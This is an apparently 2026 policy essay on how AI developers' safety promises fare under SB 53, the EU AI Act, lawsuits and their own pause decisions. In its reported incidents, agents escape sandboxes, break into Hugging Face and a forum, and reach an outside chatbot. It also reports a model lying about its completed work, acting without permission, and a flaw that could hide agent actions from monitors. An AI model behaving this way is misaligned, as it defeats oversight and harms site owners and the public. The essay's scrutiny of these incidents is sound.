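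A developer's duty to follow its own policy is different from a duty not to deploy an unsafe system, because the policy may permit unsafe deployment. Suppose a town requires restaurants only to display their own hygiene rules and obey them. A restaurant whose rules say "the chef will consider whether the chicken is cooked" could legally serve raw chicken, as long as the chef considered it first. It could not do so in a town that forbids restaurants to serve food likely to make people ill.

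SB 53 is mostly a law of the first kind. A developer's framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. This fills a gap in the Seoul commitments, which let companies leave out loss of control. But the company chooses its own thresholds and what to do when a model reaches them. It can also change the framework, though if the change is material it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

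The law therefore makes a company's promises enforceable but also gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer that wrote "we will not release a model unless outside experts agree that it is controllable" could be penalized for breaking that rule, and would face much less risk if it had written "we will take expert views into account." SB 53 also might not cover a company's best-known promises. Anthropic states that it uses separate compliance documents to address laws that have their own definitions of catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily mean breaking the framework that California enforces.

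One rule in SB 53 applies whatever a company's framework says. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, so a company that chooses a weak policy can't legally present it as a strong one. The rule exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The law's definitions leave other gaps. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 releases fall below that threshold. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury or fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody in the July attack, so it isn't clear that the company had to report it under this law.

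The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum for a single violation is $1 million, while OpenAI, according to Basu, was reportedly seeking $30 billion in private funding in September. A fine might still matter if it drew publicity or if a court found many violations, but a company that expected to earn billions from a release could easily afford it.

New York nearly adopted a duty of the second kind. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar ban.

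There are serious arguments against such a ban. "Unreasonable" is vague, so a developer might not know whether it had broken the law until a court decided years later. Developers might also withhold useful models for fear of being blamed for what criminals did with them. But courts already judge whether drivers, doctors and manufacturers have acted reasonably, and most do so without a precise formula. With superintelligence, the bigger weakness may be that a lawsuit after a disaster comes too late, so a ban would have to work mainly by deterring companies or by letting the state obtain a court order before release.

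The EU comes closer to giving regulators that power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the European Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can ask the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, which is much harder to treat as a business expense.

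Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to decide in advance which systemic risks are acceptable, and to develop, release or use a model only if its risks meet that standard. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act.

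This is the closest existing legal counterpart to OpenAI's principle, though the companies still propose what counts as acceptable. The Commission can challenge their judgement, which California can't easily do under SB 53. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and its main powers concern models on the European market. A developer that kept a superintelligent system in an American data centre for its own research might never have to show it to the Commission.

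### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta also sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the July break-in. He had announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for information at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

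The state relies on two general laws that are much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers serious interference with rights that a community shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ran dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth before safety.

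According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by providing little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

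OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, its stronger safeguards and the independent investigation (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers have indeed had similar incidents. That may be a good reason for California to look at them too, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

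The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, return any money it obtained improperly and give up its profits from the practices. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total would depend on how the court counted violations. The two defendants would owe $400,000 between them if the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

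The nuisance claim could have the widest effect, because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone. California courts have held companies liable under this kind of claim for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous, and those companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million. But lead paint was already in many houses, while much of the danger from OpenAI's tests lies in what future agents might do, so the state will have to persuade the court that this danger is serious enough now. If it succeeds, a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI trains and tests its models, which neither SB 53 nor the White House accord does directly.

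### When a safety statement can create liability

A company can be liable for what it says about safety even if no law required it to say anything. In California, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that any particular person relied on it. The statement doesn't have to be an advertisement. In 2002, the California Supreme Court allowed a case against Nike to proceed over letters and press releases about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike later settled, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

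Other states are making similar claims. Florida sued several OpenAI companies and Altman personally on 1 June (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that its product was safe while it encouraged harm, including self-harm and violence (Associated Press, 2026). It concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, not loss of control, but it also treats assurances of safety as a possible breach of consumer law.

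How easily a statement creates liability depends on how specific it is and whether it concerns the present or the future. "We care deeply about safety" is probably too vague to be proved false. "We run dangerous tests on isolated computers and monitor them constantly" describes facts that a court can check. "We will never deploy a superintelligence that we can't control" is a promise, and breaking it doesn't by itself make it a lie. The state would usually have to show that the company didn't mean the promise when it made it, or that the promise implied something false about the company's existing plans or abilities. Consumer law is therefore much more effective against a company that exaggerates today's safeguards than against one that later abandons a principle about superintelligence.

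Securities law protects investors in a similar way. A company that sells shares, whether privately or on a stock exchange, may not mislead buyers about facts that would matter to them. In most fraud cases, investors must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. But a company can be liable for a serious misstatement in the document that first offers its shares to the public, even if it made an honest mistake.

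This gives companies a strong reason to be frank with investors. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't told. But a company can't protect itself by describing a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning in general terms about security failures without mentioning one it had already found. An AI company that had already lost control of its agents could face the same objection if it told investors only that it "might" do so.

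Even a successful securities case would compensate only investors for their losses, not the public for being put in danger. Securities law also wouldn't stop a company from deploying an unsafe system if the company had described the risk honestly before investors bought their shares.

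## What companies have done compared with what they said

The law rarely punishes companies for abandoning safety promises, so these promises depend mostly on companies' willingness to keep them. No developer has announced a superintelligent system, so none has yet had to choose between deploying one and holding it back. The best evidence of how they would choose is how they acted when they had to fulfill more immediate promises.

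These promises fall into four categories. A company has kept a promise if the situation it covers arose and the company did what it had said, and broken it if the company did something else. It has revised the promise if it changed the wording before the promise applied, in time to avoid the choice. A promise is untested if the situation hasn't arisen. Companies also sometimes hold back when no promise requires it, which is further evidence of how they might treat a superintelligence.

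Nearly all of these texts allow for changes, and some changes are improvements, so revising a promise isn't the same as breaking it. But the promises offer little protection if companies tend to revise them shortly before they become hard to keep. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI dropped its Charter's promise to help a careful rival that was close to building AGI. Four months later, it launched GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that Astra comes meaningfully close to AGI, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Brockman's personal opinion that "we're there".

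If Brockman is right, some of OpenAI's rivals were presumably close to AGI too, and under the Charter OpenAI would have had to decide whether any of them was careful enough to deserve its help. It might never have acted on the clause, because it doesn't officially call Astra AGI and the clause always let it judge its rivals for itself, but it no longer has to explain a decision not to help them.

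Whether companies have kept smaller promises is useful evidence because the same executives, facing similar investors and rivals, would decide what to do with a superintelligence. But smaller promises are much easier to keep. Publishing a test report on time takes a few people a few days, while holding back a superintelligent system could mean giving up the most valuable product anyone has ever made. A company that breaks easy promises is therefore hard to trust with harder ones, but keeping them is only weak evidence that it would hold back a superintelligence. The best evidence comes from promises that a company could keep only by delaying a release or giving up part of its lead.

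### What the compliance studies measured

In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release, protect the weights of unreleased models and report what their models can do. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using information the company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators). Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, took the top six places.

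The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average across three indicators was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Weight security matters here because a developer's promise to withhold a dangerous model doesn't bind someone who steals it. But Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish such information. Some signatories also build few models of their own and had little to protect. Outsiders couldn't verify the promise, so it's unclear from the low scores how many companies kept it.

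The indicators on testing record only whether a company tested its models, so a company that found a model dangerous and released it anyway could still have passed.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Almost none of the frameworks gave a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or named a capability at which it would pause development. A promise to pause is hard to break if the policy doesn't specify when the company would do so. SaferAI rated documents rather than behaviour, so the scores don't measure how carefully the companies act.

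Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The twelve companies SaferAI rated are all among the twenty signatories, which suggests that about three in five signatories had published a framework by the end of that year, some of them late.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), had still not published full frameworks in mid-2026. Z.ai defers to government guidance on the gravest risks, an approach the Index's reviewers called "complete passivity". The Seoul text set a date for publishing a framework, so failing to publish one is a much clearer breach than most.

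The AI Safety Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven experts read public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, then graded each company in six areas. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that could threaten humanity. This was a slight improvement on the previous edition, in which every company got a D or an F (Fortune, 2025).

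The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. They judged that reassuring statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. They concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes more broadly that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

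The Index also describes how the same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. A company can have respectable reasons for doing this, such as believing that democracies need the technology to defend themselves. But it is easy to ban a use before any customer offers to pay for it. Promises to withhold superintelligence have the same weakness, because companies made them before they had a superintelligence to sell.

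The Index grades companies on research, governance and openness as well as conduct, and each reviewer chose how much weight to give the evidence, so the grades aren't a count of kept and broken promises. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, isn't neutral, since it also published the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The largest gap is that the reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the pauses that followed, so the grades omit some of the year's best and worst conduct.

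### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made its most specific promise about superintelligence in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, to be used over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, was to work out how to align a superintelligence, so the pledge was the nearest thing to a budget for meeting OpenAI's condition.

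The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied publicly that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do and that the company was committed to doing it, but he didn't say how much computing power the team had received. Citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, *Fortune* then reported that OpenAI had never given the team close to 20% and had repeatedly refused its requests.

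OpenAI could argue that the four years don't end until July 2027 and that other teams have worked on alignment since. The pledge has also become easier to keep, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI now has ten times as much, the promised amount is 2% of the total, and the company may well have used that much on alignment by now. Publishing a figure would settle the matter, and OpenAI's failure to do so counts against it. On the evidence so far, OpenAI broke its promise to the team that was meant to get the computing power.

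OpenAI pledged computing power for research on aligning models much more capable than today's. The computing power it now uses for monitoring doesn't fulfil that pledge, even belatedly, because monitoring protects against today's models.

### Late and missing safety reports

The White House commitments also required companies to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models available at the time, on 25 March 2025. It didn't publish a model card, which summarizes a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. This explanation is weak, because members of the public were already using the model, and calling it experimental didn't change the risk to them. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google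 DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was fulfilling them.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report of its own, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. This excuse had some merit because the wording of the original commitments was ambiguous. As Wang and colleagues explain, the commitments applied to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4.1 needed a report if "current" meant when the commitments were signed, but probably not if it meant when the model was released, because OpenAI already had stronger models on the market.

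xAI's lapses are harder to excuse. In February 2025, it published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. It also released Grok 4 in July without a model card, which appeared about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, rejected the claim that it hadn't tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He may have been right, but outsiders could see no results for those six weeks. The Index found a more basic fault in xAI's framework: it contains no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

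California's SB 53 has made some of these duties legally binding since January 2026. The first public dispute came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model at the High level for cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

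Most of these excuses depend on how a word is interpreted, such as "experimental", "frontier" or "autonomously". The meaning of "superintelligent" is at least as disputable, and a company would have far more to gain from deciding that its system wasn't superintelligent.

### Lapses that companies reported themselves

Some breaches are known only because the company admitted them. Anthropic, for example, disclosed lapses it found in its 2024 review, including tests finished three days late, and judged that they posed minimal risk. It had used the extra days to improve the tests, and its models were still well short of the thresholds. The delay did little harm, and a company that reports such a small breach is probably looking for larger ones.

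The admissions of 2026 are more serious. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models after a similar review. OpenAI took weeks to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki forum. It defended itself by saying that AI companies have no "clear standard" for reporting misalignment, according to TechRadar.

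That defence is partly fair, since SB 53 covers only certain kinds of incident. But a company can tell a website's owner that its software has taken over the site even without an industry standard.

These admissions are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a developer that searches hundreds of millions of records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. If the public punishes only the companies that disclose problems, companies will have a reason to search less carefully.

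### How the summer's pauses compared with the rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a rule about pausing development at the Critical level, which resembles the commitment on superintelligence. In August 2026, Astra brought that rule close to a real test for the first time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety.

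According to its 18 August account, OpenAI stopped a good deal of work after the break-in. In its research clusters, it halted work that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access, then cleared each project individually to resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Many tests and training runs involving Astra had to wait until staff could move them to better-isolated computers, and staff moved safety research first. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI gave no date for starting it.

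OpenAI therefore seems to have kept its promise, though it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. TechSpot notes that OpenAI never said when the slowdown began or when it planned to return to its normal pace, and wonders whether a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the company. The four weeks before Astra's release may have been enough, given that OpenAI put many of its best engineers on the problem. But nobody could easily have shown otherwise, because the framework's rule set no minimum time and required no outside approval.

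Anthropic was pausing some of its work at about the same time, without outsiders knowing. In mid-August, it said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in its latest report were in place. On 1 September, it disclosed that after the July incidents it had stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company had also paused outside cyberattack tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests. By then, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed with real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes, but some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them or update the monitoring.

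These two statements are compatible, since a company can decide that its models are safe enough to keep developing and still stop the training that has caused trouble. The pause also took about 150 engineers away from product work. Anthropic moved them to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning. But Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the pause, and the public learned of it only when it was mostly over.

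Anthropic and OpenAI kept competing. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*, links to a 22 September post about three new models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and "a new price war". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, sees the two companies as competing to appear more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lose customers. Both were preparing to go public, and investors might have seen a short pause as a sign of good management.

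Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards. He called the pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Each company chose what to stop, for how long and when to tell anyone. The summer's pauses therefore show that companies can hold back when they want to, but they are weaker evidence that a rule would make companies do so when they don't want to.

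### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI announced a second pause in frontier model training on 25 September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, attributes the pause to an incident five days earlier, when an agent searching for information found a gap in its sandbox's filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. This was much faster than in July, when OpenAI detected the attack on Hugging Face only days after it happened.

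The pause covered training, testing and any internal work in which the latest models used tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. OpenAI also decided to abandon the training run in which the agent had escaped and begin a new one with more alignment measures, even though the old run had already penalised this kind of escape. Abandoning a run wastes costly computing time, so that decision is better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than the announcement.

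KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. (It dates the escape to 2 September, probably a slip for the 20th.) The pause therefore lasted six days from its announcement, or at most eleven from the escape. In that time, OpenAI barred its most advanced models from the internet during training and set teams of AI agents to break out of their own sandboxes. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI, because the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could have let attackers run their own code on other companies' systems.

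OpenAI alone judged whether it had met its condition for resuming. It announced the restart three weeks afterwards, on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters reports that neither organisation had verified this. OpenAI could have made the pause more convincing by asking them to check the repairs before it resumed training.

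ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models stayed available throughout the pause. OpenAI held its annual developer conference on 29 September, in the middle of the pause, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) lists more than 20 major announcements. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the event, includes among them GPT-6.1 Sol, which comes close to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI also launched Dots, always-running personal agents that Jewiss (2026), in *Everything OpenAI Announced At DevDay 2026, Including Its Muse Alternative*, calls the company's answer to Meta's Muse.

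Releasing these products didn't break the terms of the pause, which covered only development. But it shows why a company loses less from a short pause than it might seem to, since a developer usually has finished models waiting for release and can sell them while training stops. A six-month pause would have been a much harder test.

### Models that companies withheld

OpenAI's clearest act of restraint came the same week, on 28 September, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside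 tools even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Reports differ on whether this was a delay or a cancellation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports a decision not to release the model. Zeff writes that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra and turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. On that account, OpenAI never lifted the restriction on the model.

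This case is the closest so far to the principle. OpenAI had a finished model and a launch date, but found that the model was badly aligned and kept it from the public. Altman had written in April that the company would err on the side of caution, and OpenAI kept that promise.

The decision was easier because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, so customers didn't have to go elsewhere. The faults would also have annoyed customers, who don't want to pay for an assistant that misreports its work. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons for its decision. With a superintelligence, safety and commercial interest might conflict, because customers could be happy with a system even if its developers didn't know whether they could control it.

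Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026 because people might misuse it. The company claimed that the model could find thousands of unpatched security holes across every major operating system and browser, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. About two months later, Anthropic released a safer version, which one of its executives described as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had similarly delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the model in stages over most of a year.

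In both cases the company later offered a version it considered acceptable, as one would expect from a rule that delays deployment until a condition is met. But the danger was misuse, which a company can reduce by blocking certain requests. Blocking requests would give much less protection against a system with dangerous aims of its own.

A delay isn't always evidence of a company's restraint. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 after the US government raised concerns about cyberattacks. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with the company, and that OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July. The delay of a few weeks doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without the government's involvement, but it does show that officials can hold back a release even without a law like the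 one New York nearly passed.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Most of the 2026 pauses followed an accident. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who many people believe works at OpenAI, welcomed the summer's pauses but hoped that companies would act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Anthropic appears to have done so in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

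Anthropic's policy probably didn't require this, because protecting its weights against the most capable states had been only a recommendation since February. The company therefore chose to do some of what the old policy would have required.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The delay may have set Anthropic back less than this suggests, because researchers could have used the time to improve the data and methods for the run, and pretraining is only one stage before release. Anthropic also had other models to work on and sell. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's disclosure. Since the company set no end date, outsiders can't yet say how long the delay will last.

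Amodei argues more generally that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points" to act on its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. The record supports Mowshowitz's more qualified view. Anthropic gave something up with the six-week delay and the withholding of Mythos, but it also dropped its best-known promise when keeping it might have meant giving up much more.

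Anthropic has now added a promise to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is short and experimental, but it limits internal use, where most promises are weakest. Evaluators inside the company could check compliance by comparing the date training ended with the date researchers started using the model. They would have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of which models advance the frontier, unless the company let them decide that.

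### The record so far

| Case | What happened | Category |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival near AGI | Absent from its principles of April 2026 | Revised before it applied |
| Promises to pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta | All four weakened or dropped them | Revised before they applied |
| Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 | About twelve of twenty companies had one by the end of 2025 | Kept by most, some of them late; broken by others |
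| OpenAI's 20% for Superalignment | The team reportedly never got it; OpenAI has published no figure | Broken, on the evidence so far |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three weeks late | Broken, then made good; Google disagrees |
| OpenAI's report on GPT-4.1 | Never published | Probably kept, if "frontier" meant the frontier at release |
| xAI's revised safety framework | Three months late | Broken, then made good |
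| Anthropic's test schedule in 2024 | Three days late, by its own admission | Broken, with little effect |
| OpenAI's rule for models at the Critical level | Two-week pause in some training; Astra out within four weeks | Kept, by its own judgement |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Several weeks for riskier training | No promise clearly required it |
| OpenAI's September pause | Six to eleven days; other products released meanwhile | Kept a general promise to act when safety falls behind |
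| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld because of deception and unauthorised actions | Kept a general promise of caution |
| Claude Mythos | Withheld for about two months, then released in a safer version | Voluntary restraint |
| GPT-5.6 | Delayed for a few weeks during a government review | Outside pressure |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least six weeks, with no end date | Voluntary restraint |
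| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research | Announced in November 2026 | Not yet tested |
| Promises by OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to withhold, stop developing or never build an unsafe superintelligence | No company has announced such a system | Not yet tested |

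## Proposals for limits shared by all developers

The companies that held back in 2026 each decided alone when to stop and resume, and their rivals could continue. Between July and November, AI staff and executives proposed rules that would apply to every frontier developer. The first proposal was only for governments to prepare for a slowdown, while the last two would require developers to wait or prove they had enough safeguards.

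### The July letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that society may need the option to buy time. They add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

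Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which helped it attract people who disagree about how great the danger is. It had 1,224 signatures within a day or so, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. In an early tally, 546 signatories worked at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%). Amodei, Pachocki and Sutskever signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. According to Mowshowitz, xAI was the only leading developer conspicuously missing.

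Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter's wording was far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the bridge's effect on commuting. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter is vague about the danger but thinks it had to be, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. The letter imposed no duty on any company. Its main effect was to show that many people building these systems wanted a way to slow everyone down, which made it harder to dismiss the idea as one held only by outsiders.

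In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the legislators who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI urged developers to work together, not only to prepare. They called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's plan and outline of a law

Amodei published his own plan eight days later. In Amodei's September essay, pacing doesn't mean halting training. It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He proposes three steps:

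1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They agreed easily partly because nobody had yet said how much slower the pace should be. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman explaining to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

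On 30 November, Amodei followed the plan with an outline of a law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A developer assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed third parties test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
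3. Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier developer.
4. A developer waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. At certain capability thresholds, the law blocks the training or deployment of models whose safety and security haven't improved to match.

The fourth part is the "speed limit", for which Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those 14 days, its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work.

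The wait limits how often AI can improve itself. If each model has to wait 90 days before helping to build its successor, a chain of models can have at most about four generations a year, however fast training becomes. A 60-day wait allows about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. Companies don't produce new frontier models every two weeks, so Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly restricts today's pace. The longer wait would matter a great deal if AI began to design successors in weeks. But neither version limits how much capabilities can increase from one generation to the next, and developers could continue their research with the previous model during the wait.

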